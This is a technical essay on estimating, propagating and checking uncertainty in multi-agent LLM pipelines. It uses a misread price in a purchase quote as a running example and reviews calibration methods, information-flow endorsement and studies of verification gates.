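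To check the promise, the analysis works backwards from the end of the function. At each step it multiplies by the reliability of the operation and replaces the calculated variable with the variables it came from. It counts only runs in which every relevant operation works, so it leaves out runs that reach the right answer by luck. Where the program branches, the result also depends on the reliability of the condition, because a fault there could send the program the wrong way. The analysis then keeps the least reliable path.

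One of Carbin and colleagues' examples comes from a video encoder. The function compares a block of 16 × 16 pixels with 20 earlier blocks and returns the most similar one. Each pass contains 2,564 unreliable operations, and each operation fails once in ten million times. Over 20 passes, that gives

(1 − 10⁻⁷)⁵¹²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.994885

The programmer required a reliability of 0.99, so the function passes. To find out how much reliability such a function needs, Carbin and colleagues encoded 17 videos using a reliable version that they had changed to return the worst block in a fixed share of cases. At 98% reliability, the loss of quality stayed just under 1%.

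If we treat the model calls in the purchase as unreliable operations, the same analysis gives the recommendation a lower bound of 0.903 × R(scan), which meets a requirement of 0.90 × R(scan) but not one of 0.95 × R(scan). In Rely, if a loop has no fixed limit and each pass can add an error to a value carried over from the previous pass, the only safe lower bound on that value's reliability is zero. By the same reasoning, an agent that keeps revising its own output until it decides to stop has no guaranteed reliability unless the program limits the number of rounds.

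Rely gives each kind of operation a fixed, known chance of failing, regardless of the data and of what happened before. This is reasonable for bits flipped by stray particles, but not for a model's errors. Suppose the extraction model reads 99% of prices correctly on the 90% of scans that are sharp, and 59% on the 10% that are faint. Its average is 95%. But for a faint scan, the chance that all three steps are right is 0.59 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 56%, so the "lower bound" of 0.903 is false for quotes from faint scans, where the company most needs it.

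Whether failures are independent matters much less for the hardware than for a model. In the video example, adding up the failure rates, which doesn't require independence, gives a worst-case reliability of 0.994872. This is almost the same as the product because the failure rates are one in ten million. For a model that fails once in fifty steps, the reliability over fifty steps is 0.36 if the failures are independent, but it could be as low as zero if they are not.

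Rely also defines a correct result as the one the program would produce on perfect hardware. A language model on perfect hardware can still read €92 as €42, and every repetition of that run would count as correct under this definition. The company therefore has to compare the model's output with the paper original, separately for sharp and faint scans, for the bound to hold for both.

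## Getting the numbers from a model and testing them

The rules for combining reliabilities all require a reliability for each step. The extraction model's 95% reliability for prices is an average over sharp and faint scans. To treat sharp and faint scans differently, the pipeline needs an estimate for each price it extracts, before anyone has checked that price against the paper original.

### Four estimates for one output

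The estimate that takes the least compute multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer, which are also used to calculate perplexity. If the model writes the price as two digits with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the result is 0.97. This measures how likely the model is to produce that text from that scan. Long answers get a low product even when they are right, and when an answer has several correct wordings, each gets only part of the probability. The estimate doesn't help with the misread price, because a model that misreads a faint 9 as a 4 gives the 4 a high probability.

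An engineer can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even if the provider hides the token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on stated confidence as mixed. Early work found large models roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but training on human feedback can make their stated confidence less reliable and more often too high. The percentage is also generated text, based on the same scan as the answer, so a model that has misread the digit may well state 99%.

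Another method asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and measures how much the answers differ. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Suppose ten answers include "€42" five times, "42 euros" three times and "€92" twice. Treated as three different strings, they have an entropy of 1.49 bits. Grouped by meaning, they split 8 to 2, and the entropy is 0.72 bits. The original method adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group instead of counting them. Lin and colleagues note that grouping is harder for actions than for sentences, because whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences. For example, whether one order for 1,000 units is equivalent to two orders for 500 may depend on the delivery charges.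 If the model answers "€42" all ten times, the entropy is zero whether or not that answer is correct.

The last method uses the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while generating an answer. A small classifier called a probe can learn to estimate uncertainty from them. One type predicts semantic entropy from a single run, so the model doesn't have to generate several answers, but it also learns to give a low score whenever those answers would agree, even if they are wrong. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained its probe on whether each answer was wrong. A probe of this kind could catch a consistent misreading if its training data contained similar ones. But if a faint 9 produces the same internal state as a printed 4, no probe can distinguish them.

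### Ranking errors and stating probabilities

Shi and colleagues compared several of these estimates on the same answers. Their agents answered 1,024 questions in each of three settings. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions need several unstated reasoning steps. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

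| Estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy (spread of next-token probabilities) | 0.713 | 0.798 | 0.660 |
| Semantic entropy, ten runs | 0.753 | 0.830 | 0.692 |
| Probe that predicts semantic entropy | 0.690 | 0.788 | 0.670 |
| Probe trained on wrong answers | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.719 |

The probe trained on errors did best, but it had the advantage of learning from 512 labelled questions per setting, while the entropy scores needed no training. Its lead made little practical difference on StrategyQA. After the 30% of answers with the highest risk scores were rejected, 74.7% of the remaining answers were right using the probe's scores, compared with 74.5% using semantic entropy.

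AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that states 98% for all its wrong answers and 99% for all its right ones has a perfect AUROC, but its percentages are useless as probabilities. For those, the estimate has to be calibrated. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, calibration means that

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that the model states. Calibration isn't enough either. In the earlier example with 90% sharp and 10% faint scans, an estimator that always states 95% is perfectly calibrated over all the scans but can't pick out the faint ones. One that states 99% for sharp scans and 59% for faint ones is also calibrated and much more useful.

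The Brier score, the average of (*c* − *Y*)², distinguishes the two. Lower is better, and the score is 0.0475 for the constant 95% and about 0.033 for the estimator that separates the scans. Lin and colleagues describe how the score breaks down into one part for calibration, one that rewards separating easy cases from hard ones, and one that depends only on the overall success rate.

A calibrated estimator may still be poor at choosing between two readings of one quote. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which confidence scores with good overall calibration were often poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. For choosing between €42 and €92, an overconfident score that is higher for the right reading is better than a calibrated score that is the same for both.

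### Weighting steps and tracing what they inherit

Each of these estimates covers one output. When the budget model receives €42 and compares €42,000 with €50,000, its confidence in its answer may be almost total, and justified given the number it received. Several methods therefore carry forward uncertainty from earlier steps.

*SAUP* (2024) weights each step's uncertainty according to the situation. Shi and colleagues say the weights reflect how far the agent's reasoning has drifted and how well it fits what the agent has observed. As a simplified illustration, suppose three steps have uncertainties of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.03. Their plain average is 0.16, but if the second step counts three times as much as each of the others, the average rises to 0.26. The version with learned weights needs hand-labelled examples, which are costly and may not carry over to very complex tasks. The method also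 assumes that each step's uncertainty is accurate. If the model assigns low uncertainty to the misread price, the total stays low even when that step has a large weight.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, instead divide a step's uncertainty into an intrinsic part, which remains once all earlier decisions are known, and an extrinsic part, which the step inherits from them. For decision *y*ₜ at step *t* of a task *x*,

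*H*(*y*ₜ | *x*) = *H*(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*) + Σᵢ *I*(*y*ₜ; *y*ᵢ | *y*ᵢ₊₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *x*)

where *I* is mutual information and the sum runs over the earlier steps. Suppose readings of the price again split 8 to 2 between €42 and €92, and the budget model always recommends buying at €42 and never at €92. Once the price is known, the recommendation is certain, so the intrinsic part is zero. Over many runs, though, the recommendation is "buy" 80% of the time and "do not buy" 20%, an entropy of 0.72 bits, and all of it is inherited. An estimate that looked only at the budget step would have missed it.

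Computing the inherited uncertainty exactly would require exploring every branch a run could take, so Duan and colleagues sample ten complete runs, with ten alternatives at every step. To estimate how much uncertainty a step inherits, they measure how much the alternatives at each earlier step differ from the one the run followed. The later step's own answers cancel out of this approximation, so a split between €42 and €43 would add to the recommendation's uncertainty even though the company should buy at either price. The method also measures differences by matching strings of characters, so two sentences that differ only in whether the price is €42 or €92 would count as close. If every sample misreads the price in the same way, the recommendation inherits no uncertainty from that step.

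Duan and colleagues compared UProp with seven estimates for single outputs, averaged over the steps, on five models including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3. UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771 on tasks in a Linux system and 0.628 on StrategyQA, compared with 0.748 and 0.593 for the best baseline, ordinary entropy over sampled answers. When they removed the inherited part, the Linux average fell to about 0.718. That is below the baseline, so the drop probably overstates how much the inherited part contributes. UProp's gain of 0.023 over the baseline is a safer estimate of that contribution.

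### Passing uncertainty through a graph of agents

UProp follows one agent from step to step, but in many pipelines an agent receives messages from several others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, represent a run as a graph in which each output is a node and its parents are the earlier outputs it used. The probability *r*ᵥ that output *v* is wrong is

*r*ᵥ = 1 − (1 − *u*ᵥ) ∏ₚ (1 − *α*ₚᵥ*r*ₚ)

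Here *u*ᵥ is the agent's own uncertainty, taken from token probabilities or stated confidence. The term *r*ₚ is the uncertainty already calculated for parent *p*, and *α*ₚᵥ is the probability that the agent accepts an error from that parent. If every *α* is 1 and each agent has one parent, the formula reduces to multiplying the reliabilities of the steps.

One of their examples is a school maths problem about four painters, each of whom worked 189 hours. Two agents wrongly divided by four and answered 47.25, and one answered 189. A fourth agent summarised their work and followed the two that were wrong.

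| Agent | Own uncertainty | Acceptance by the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Maths (wrong) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Science (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Code (right) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Summariser (wrong) | 0.10 | – |

The summariser's own uncertainty was only 0.10, but the formula gives

1 − 0.90 × (1 − 0.18) × (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.015) ≈ 0.469

The formula assumes that errors from different parents are independent, but here two agents made the same mistake. It also can't count agreement as support, because each additional parent can only raise *r*ᵥ or leave it unchanged. A second, independent reading of €42 would make the price look less reliable, when it should make it look more reliable. The formula is better suited to the purchase, where every step has to be right, than to double readings.

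The acceptance values come from the agents, which report afterwards how much they relied on each message. When a parent was wrong, agents that reported the least reliance repeated its error 5.0% of the time, and those that reported the most repeated it 97.3% of the time. However, these reports added little to the final estimate. Setting every *α* to 1 reduced the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.044 in the tests with Qwen3-8B, so most of the benefit came from carrying the earlier uncertainty forward at all.

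The tests covered maths, medical and programming questions, four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and three ways of connecting four agents. For final answers, the median gain in AUROC over the agent's own estimate was 7.3%. On medical questions with Qwen3-8B in a chain, AUROC rose from 0.754 to 0.842 using token probabilities and from 0.600 to 0.791 using stated confidence. In the same test, UProp reached 0.650, below plain token probabilities, and took 11.3 seconds per question instead of 1.3. Some results got worse, such as those on maths problems with Qwen3-14B in a chain, where AUROC using token probabilities fell from 0.715 to 0.677.

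Liu and colleagues also report an average gain of 47.58% for intermediate agents on another measure, the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio is 0 if discarding the most uncertain outputs works no better than discarding at random, and 1 if it works perfectly. The gains are relative, so a small rise can produce a large percentage when the starting value is close to zero. In one case, a rise from 0.045 to 0.209 counts as 361%. Both measures test how well the scores rank outputs, so the tests don't establish that about 47% of outputs with a score of 0.469 are wrong.

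### Passing on the alternatives

Suppose the budget model receives "€42, 80% reliable" and then reads a covering e-mail that mentions a total of €92,000. The score shows that the price may be wrong, but it doesn't include the other reading. If the model had received €42 with a weight of 0.8 and €92 with a weight of 0.2, it could use the e-mail to choose between them.

LProp, the method by Shi and colleagues, passes on such a list. Each candidate answer has a weight and 64 numbers that summarise the model's internal state for that answer. When new evidence arrives, a trained function updates the weights. In its simplest form,

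new weight of *i* ∝ old weight of *i* × exp(*Δ*ᵢ)

where *Δ*ᵢ measures how much the evidence favours candidate *i*. If the e-mail gives €92 a *Δ* of 3 and €42 a *Δ* of 0, the weights change from 0.8 and 0.2 to about 0.17 and 0.83, and the answer switches to €92. For tasks with several candidates, the function can also mix in the probabilities that the new evidence suggests by itself.

The list of candidates stays fixed after the first step. For open questions, it consists of four sampled answers and an "other" category, which can gain weight but can't be chosen as the answer. If all four samples are €42, the agent can doubt that price later but can't correct it to €92.

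Shi and colleagues compared LProp with *SAUP*, UProp and two other methods. One of those two, AUQ, keeps the agent's stated confidence and explanations in memory and makes the agent reconsider when its confidence is low. Each cell below gives the AUROC with Qwen3-8B, then with Mistral 7B.

| Test | SAUP | UProp | AUQ | LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
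| StrategyQA | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.62 |
| MMLU mathematics | 0.65 / 0.37 | 0.64 / 0.45 | 0.67 / 0.37 | 0.81 / 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.65 / 0.58 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.85 |

LProp also gave the best answers in all eight settings, although on mathematics with Qwen3-8B its lead was only 0.3 percentage points. It used 71% fewer tokens than UProp on average. Passing on only the candidates' probabilities, or a 128-token text summary, repaired fewer errors than also passing on the internal numbers.

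The comparison favours LProp in two ways. Its update function learned from 512 to 4,096 training questions per setting, mostly of the same kind as the test questions, whereas the other methods were trained only where they required it. *SAUP* and UProp also don't revise answers, so Shi and colleagues added a step in which the agent reconsidered its answer after receiving the uncertainty score. If the score described the run before that step but the test checked the answer after it, a mismatch between them could help explain the values below 0.5. LProp also needs access to the model's internal states, and its trained parts generally have to be refitted for a different model.

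### From calibrated steps to a calibrated run

The papers on UProp, PropUQ-MAS and LProp mainly test whether uncertain runs fail more often than others. Lin and colleagues ask whether the probability given for a whole run's success is right, and show that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an agent takes two steps that each succeed half of the time, and states 50% confidence at both, which is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that one coin flip decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the run succeeds half of the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in either case.

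For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the exact probability that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two steps have success rates of 95% and 97%, the probability that both succeed is 92.2% when the correlation between their successes, *ρ*, is 0, and 94.0% when *ρ* is 0.5. For runs with more than two steps, correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the probability that every step succeeds.

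Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated environment where an agent acts and observes the results. In both models they tested, successes at different steps tended to occur together, and beyond the first few steps, multiplying the success rates underestimated the chance that every step would succeed. This is compatible with the earlier findings that long runs go worse than expected from short ones. A persistent error lowers the success rates of several later steps, so multiplying those rates counts one mistake several times. In chains of ordinary questions, the effect was clear in only one of four conditions, and only barely. If a product of stated confidences is much too high, this kind of dependence can't be the whole explanation, and an engineer should suspect the confidences.

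Their evaluation protocol, Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error (TC-ECE), skips the multiplication. At set points during a run, it takes the current estimate that the whole run will succeed and compares it with the eventual outcome. Each checkpoint needs its own result, based on the runs that got that far, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the agent states 60% throughout:

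| Checkpoint | Runs that reach it | Stated chance of success | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 5 | 100 | 60% | 70% |
| Step 40 | 50 | 60% | 40% |
| Both together | 150 | 60% | 60% |

The combined row looks perfect, although the agent is far too confident at step 40. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, where pooling the checkpoints hid the agents' overconfidence late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. An engineer who plans to use stated confidence should therefore first check that it predicts failures better than the step number does.

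A pipeline needs more than a well-calibrated number to choose its next step, because different sources of uncertainty call for different responses. Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers partly by which of five sources they address.

| Source | Example in the purchase | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the task | The quote doesn't state whether the price includes tax | Ask the supplier |
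| Missing knowledge | The model doesn't know the usual price of the part | Look it up |
| Tools and environment | The supplier's portal returns an old price | Query again or use another source |
| Accumulated errors | The total depends on a misread price | Go back to the scan and redo the later steps |
| Other agents | Two similarly trained models agree on €42 | Give their agreement less weight |

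If the pipeline stores only "70% reliable", it can't choose between these, so it helps to record which step and source the uncertainty came from.

### Testing 200 prices

The company can use old quotes to test calibration on its own pipeline. Suppose the extraction model extracts the prices from 200 old quotes and outputs a confidence for each price, and an employee checks every price against the original quote. The table groups the prices by stated confidence. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy, calculated with Wilson's formula for proportions.

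| Confidence band | Prices | Average stated | Right | Observed accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 20 | 60% | 11 | 55% | 34–74% |
| 70–79% | 20 | 75% | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 80–89% | 30 | 85% | 24 | 80% | 63–90% |
| 90–97% | 50 | 95% | 44 | 88% | 76–94% |
| 98–100% | 80 | 99% | 74 | 92.5% | 85–97% |

The model is overconfident in every band, but only the last two rows are good evidence of this on their own. If the model were right 99% of the time in the top band, six or more errors in 80 prices would happen in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. In the second band, 14 right answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of 75%, but also with 50% or 85%, because the margin of error is about ±20 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many prices, and reducing it to 5 points takes more than 300. Even 20 right answers out of 20 would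 leave a confidence interval for the true accuracy of 84% to 100%.

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between stated and observed accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs in each band:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |observedₘ − statedₘ|

where *n*ₘ is the number of outputs in band *m* and *n* is the total. For this table the ECE is 6.1 percentage points. Different bands would give a different value, and Lin and colleagues warn that such choices can change which of two methods comes out ahead. Small bands also inflate it. If a model is right exactly 70% of the time and says so, a band of 20 will still be off by about 8 points on average, just by chance. An ECE should therefore come with the table behind it.

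After the test, the pipeline could replace a stated 99% with 92%, but the company should check the new figure on quotes it didn't use to calculate it. The adjustment doesn't identify the six wrong prices in the top band, and a confidently misread €42 would be one of them. A property of the scan, such as its contrast, might identify them, so the employee should record that too. Only about 20 of the 200 quotes may be faint, which is too few for a reliable figure, so it makes sense to collect more faint quotes before adding more sharp ones. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99% of a group is right, the company would need about 300 prices from that group with no errors. It would also have to repeat the test after changing the model or its instructions.

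## Where to check, and when a check may clear a mark

In the calibration test, an employee compared each extracted price with the paper quote. A match is a good reason to remove the mark from that price. Approval from another model that has only read the finished recommendation is a much weaker reason. A check can clear a mark only if it brings in new evidence that is independent of the step that produced the value and that would probably have turned out differently if the value were wrong.

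### How much a passed check proves

Suppose a value is wrong with probability *e* before a check. The check passes wrong values with probability *f* and right values with probability *t*. If the value passes, the probability that it is still wrong is

*ef* / (*ef* + (1 − *e*)*t*)

The extraction model misreads 5% of prices. An employee who checks them against the paper quote might pass 2% of the wrong prices and 99% of the right ones, which leaves an error rate of 0.1% among the prices that pass. A reviewer who passes half of the wrong prices and 90% of the right ones lowers the rate only to 2.8%. If a reviewer passes wrong and right prices equally often, the rate stays at 5%, however strict the review seems. A pipeline with graded marks can store the new error rate, while one with a yes-or-no mark needs a threshold, set beforehand, for clearing the mark.

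The checks available in the purchase differ mainly in what they compare:

| Check | What it compares | The misread €42 | What it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup in the original | Stored price and paper quote | Usually found | A price the supplier printed wrongly |
| Recomputation | Total and price times quantity | Missed | Errors in the price or quantity |
| Second model with the scan | Two readings of one image | Found if the readings differ | Misreadings that both models share |
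| Reviewer with only the final text | Statements in the text | Found if €42 looks implausible | Plausible, consistent errors |

Recomputing the total only rules out a multiplication error, so the total keeps the mark it inherited from the price. A second model used as a check may share the first one's errors. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Kurni (2026) points out that voting has the same problem, because a large majority can reflect a single mistake when several agents work from one wrong source.

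A reviewer without the sources has to rely on plausibility, and someone who has never bought a particular part will find €42 as plausible as €92. Singh and Pawar gave four models altered financial figures without the source documents. Llama 3 70B flagged 51.4% of the altered figures, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the four, flagged 87.0%. All four did better on percentages than on dollar amounts, because an amount that is off by an eighth is still plausible for a large company. These rates don't measure how many correct figures the models would have flagged.

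### Who may clear a mark

Security researchers use "endorsement" to mean a deliberate decision to raise a value's trust label. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) defines it as treating information as more trustworthy than the information that influenced it. Its counterpart for secrets is declassification, the deliberate release of confidential information. Robust declassification, which one of the FIDES policies resembles, protects both the decision to release information and the information itself from untrusted influence. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) extends this protection to the timing of the release.

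The decision to clear a mark needs the same protection. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) describes a service that releases new data once the time of a request reaches an embargo time. If the requester supplies the time, he can get the data early, even though the comparison works correctly. The purchase would have the same weakness if the program took the contract number from the quote and compared the price with that contract. The supplier could then name an old contract with a higher price.

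Askarov and Myers define a checked endorsement, which ties the clearing of a mark to a condition. Adapted to the purchase, it could look like this:

```
endorse(price) if price = contract_price
    then total := price * 1000
    else ask_buyer
```

The price counts as trusted only in the branch where the check passed. The program must also reach the check in a trusted context, and the condition must not depend on any untrusted value except the price itself, so "endorse(*u*) if *u* = *u*′" is invalid when an attacker controls both *u* and *u*′. A supplier who writes €92 in both the quote and the covering e-mail would pass such a comparison. An agent that has already read the quote is not a trusted context, so the comparison belongs in ordinary code or in a plan the agent made beforehand.

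Checking a value against a trusted reference is also useless if the value was copied from that reference. In one of Cecchetti and colleagues' examples, a program endorses a user's guess and compares it with the stored password. If faulty code supplies the password as the guess, the comparison succeeds even though the user didn't know the password. Their remedy, transparent endorsement, forbids a program from endorsing information that its supposed author could not have seen.

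Checking for a misread price doesn't require secrecy, but the comparison can be circular. Suppose the extraction agent saves its reading of €42 in a notes database. A checking agent later searches for the supplier's price, finds that note and reports a match. The program can catch this by tracing both values back through their provenance records. If both come from the same reading of the scan, the match is no reason to clear the mark.

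Endorsement also weakens the labels' guarantees. An endorsed value may later influence what a program releases, so strict robust declassification has to forbid endorsement. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) describes a compromise called qualified robustness, which treats an endorsed value as arbitrary, much like the result of a freeze.

An engineer can test a proposed check the same way, by asking whether the company could accept every value that would pass. If the check only requires a price of at most €50, a supplier can choose any price up to €50, so the check shows that the price is affordable but not that it is correct. A check against the contract can also pass when the model misreads the paper. If the paper lists €92 but the contract price and the model's reading are both €42, the stored price is the agreed one, but not the one the supplier is asking for.

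### Wrong figures in a four-agent pipeline

The designer has to choose where in the pipeline to check, as well as what evidence to use. Singh and Pawar, whose experiments supplied the Boeing example, tested this with 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings. As in that example, four agents in turn extracted figures, computed changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. Right after the first agent finished, a program altered two or three figures per question, 346 in all, changing amounts by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

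In the first experiment, all four agents used GPT-4o mini, and two detectors examined the text after each agent. One was a GPT-4o judge without access to the sources. The other was a program that compared the numbers with reference answers, evidence from the filings and the first agent's original text. The table gives the percentage of the 346 altered figures that each detector found.

| After | GPT-4o judge | Number matching | At least one |
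|---|---|---|---|
| First agent (extraction) | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Second agent (computation) | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Third agent (writing) | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Fourth agent (review) | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

Both detectors lost the most ground when the second agent turned raw figures into calculations. The review at the end made little difference.

The rates include all 346 figures at every stage, even any that an agent had since left out, so some of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% may reflect errors that were no longer in the text. But a percentage computed from a wrong figure can stay in the text after the figure is gone, and a search for the figure would miss it.

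A later experiment compared three versions of the pipeline, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a number-matching check after the last agent, and one had the same kind of check, called a gate, at each of the three handoffs. When a gate found a wrong figure, it added a note instructing the next agent to use a corrected one.

| Result | No check | End check | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|
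| Wrong figures that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Wrong figures corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates greatly reduced the number of wrong figures, but the quality score was lower than with the end check (3.93 versus 4.44). Singh and Pawar attribute this to missing corrections. In 87 of the gates' 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong figure without inserting the right one, which left a gap in the analysis. Only one intervention concerned a correct figure. The score measured internal consistency without access to the sources, so a coherent report based on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

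The gaps arose because the next agent could ignore the gates' advice. *VReAct* (2026), a design for checking agents' work, requires the controlling program to enforce a check's verdict. In the purchase, the program could itself write €92 into the price field and recompute the total.

### Whether timing made the difference

Singh and Pawar's comparison can't establish their conclusion that when a pipeline verifies matters more than whether it does, because the end check couldn't change the report. The fall from 60.7% to 58.4% and the rise in quality from 4.16 to 4.44 are therefore presumably just variation between runs. If two versions that produce their reports in the same way can differ by 0.28 in quality, a fall of 0.51 is weaker evidence of harm than it appears.

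A fair comparison would let the end check hold back a report or return it for correction. Such a check might have done well, since number matching in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the altered figures after the last agent. Singh and Pawar also did not test pipelines that pass on structured fields or citations, which would let a late check go back to the original figure.

The results also overstate how well the gates would work in practice, because the gates have access to reference answers. A company that had a list of correct prices would hardly need a model to extract them. A real gate has to compare the extracted value with the document, which takes more work and produces its own errors.

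Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first gate, which caught 75.4% of the wrong figures, compared with 51.7% for the second and 10.7% for the third. But no version of the pipeline had only the first gate, and 70.2% of the wrong figures were still in the second agent's text despite the first gate's notes. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate. The third gate's low rate is also misleading because it is a share of all 346 figures. If all its catches were among the 24.6% still in the text, it caught more than four in ten of those. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly 90% of errors become undetectable once an agent has written them into a report.

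They also multiply the shares that escaped each gate to predict how many errors survive:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The product, 10.6%, estimates the share of errors that pass all three gates. In the paper's figures, at least one gate caught 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the estimate. The paper instead compares the 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived, and attributes the difference to reformatted numbers. Survival was lower than 23.1% because some of the errors that passed all three gates disappeared without being caught.

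The gates evidently tended to miss the same errors. The other two caught only 5 of the 85 wrong figures that the first missed, whereas independent gates would have caught about 48. This is unsurprising, since all three used the same matching method. An engineer who adds a second gate to catch what the first one misses should give it different evidence.

The experiment also favours an early gate by planting every error right after the first agent. In practice any step can introduce one. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, analyse a simple mathematical model of this. Each step makes a new error with probability *g*, and a check catches an inherited error with probability *ρ*. If a share *m* of inputs is wrong, the share of wrong outputs is

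*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *ρ*)*m*

If each step introduces new errors at a rate of *g* = 10% and there are no checks, 93% of outputs are wrong after 25 steps. If checks catch 60% of inherited errors at every step, the share settles at about 16%. Even perfect checks leave 10%, because the last step makes its errors after the last check. Anand and Singh tested these results only in simulations of the same model, so the percentages don't describe real agents. But the remaining 10% is a reason to check again just before an action.

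Checks can do harm when agents keep revising one another's answers. In the mathematical model from *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026), corrections that are both strong and late can stop the agents from settling on an answer. The paper's tests on factual questions were inconclusive. A pipeline that runs straight from quote to order has no such revision loop.

### Gates in other fields

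*Maat* (Elina, 2026) tested gates in six simulated workflows, with 6 to 15 agents each and 522 trials in total. The gates, a product of Elina's company, use fixed rules to compare each handoff with a description of what the workflow may do, such as the highest discount it may offer. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper's first version reported better scores in all six workflows, but a later audit found that three of the scoring programs had counted any early stop as a prevented error.

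Elina then reviewed all 94 stops by hand. The gate had stopped a planted error in 45 cases and an error that nobody had planted in 13. One stop was a legitimate request for help, and the other 35 were false alarms.

| Workflow | Score change, justified stops only | Score change, other stops counted as failures | False alarms among stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | +29.1% | −15.9% | 8 of 20 |
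| Hospital triage | +11.1% | −60.8% | 17 of 22 |
| Software development | +0.8% | −23.1% | 3 of 7 |
| Business process analysis | +7.7% | +7.7% | 0 of 5 |
| Online retail | +10.6% | +8.3% | 1 of 18 |
| Health insurance | +19.1% | −21.1% | 6 of 22 |

The middle columns differ so much because the first leaves out runs in which the gate stopped without a verified error. A hospital or insurer would get results closer to the other column until it repaired the rules. Elina has since fixed the faults and checked the fixes against saved outputs, but not in new runs.

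Eight of the false alarms came from answers that were correctly empty, such as a patient with no known allergies. Four came from correct decisions to pay nothing, which a rule compared with the payment expected for a valid claim. A purchasing gate could similarly flag a free sample or a blank discount field by mistake. In software development, where the gates helped least, the agents could repeatedly consult the original specification. This suggests that giving later agents access to the source can partly replace a gate.

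*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested checks that used no reference answers. Six models wrote summaries and status entries from made-up patient records in 1,638 runs. In about half of the runs, one outside document contained a misleading statement, such as a letter naming the wrong side of the body. With only access permissions and basic system checks, 19.4% of runs contained a serious error. Adding 11 fixed rules before each change to a record lowered this to 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a language model that could see all the source documents lowered it to 13.2%, which is 6.2 points below the starting level (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5 points).

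Between 64% and 68% of the blocked actions would have done no harm. But the program returned each blocked action with a reason, the agent could revise it up to twice, and the share of tasks completed successfully did not measurably fall. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive when it leads to a revision than when it ends the run, as happened in Elina's trials.

The agents usually opened the misleading document whether or not they then made an error, and 58% of the wrong statements in those cases cited it. Checking only that a statement matches its cited source would have passed many of them. Likewise, comparing €42 with the paper quote reveals a misreading, but not a mistake by the supplier.

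Both studies support checking before a record changes or a value moves on. Neither compared early and late checks that had the same evidence and the same power to act, so how much the timing itself contributes is unknown, in finance or elsewhere.

### Placing checks in the purchase

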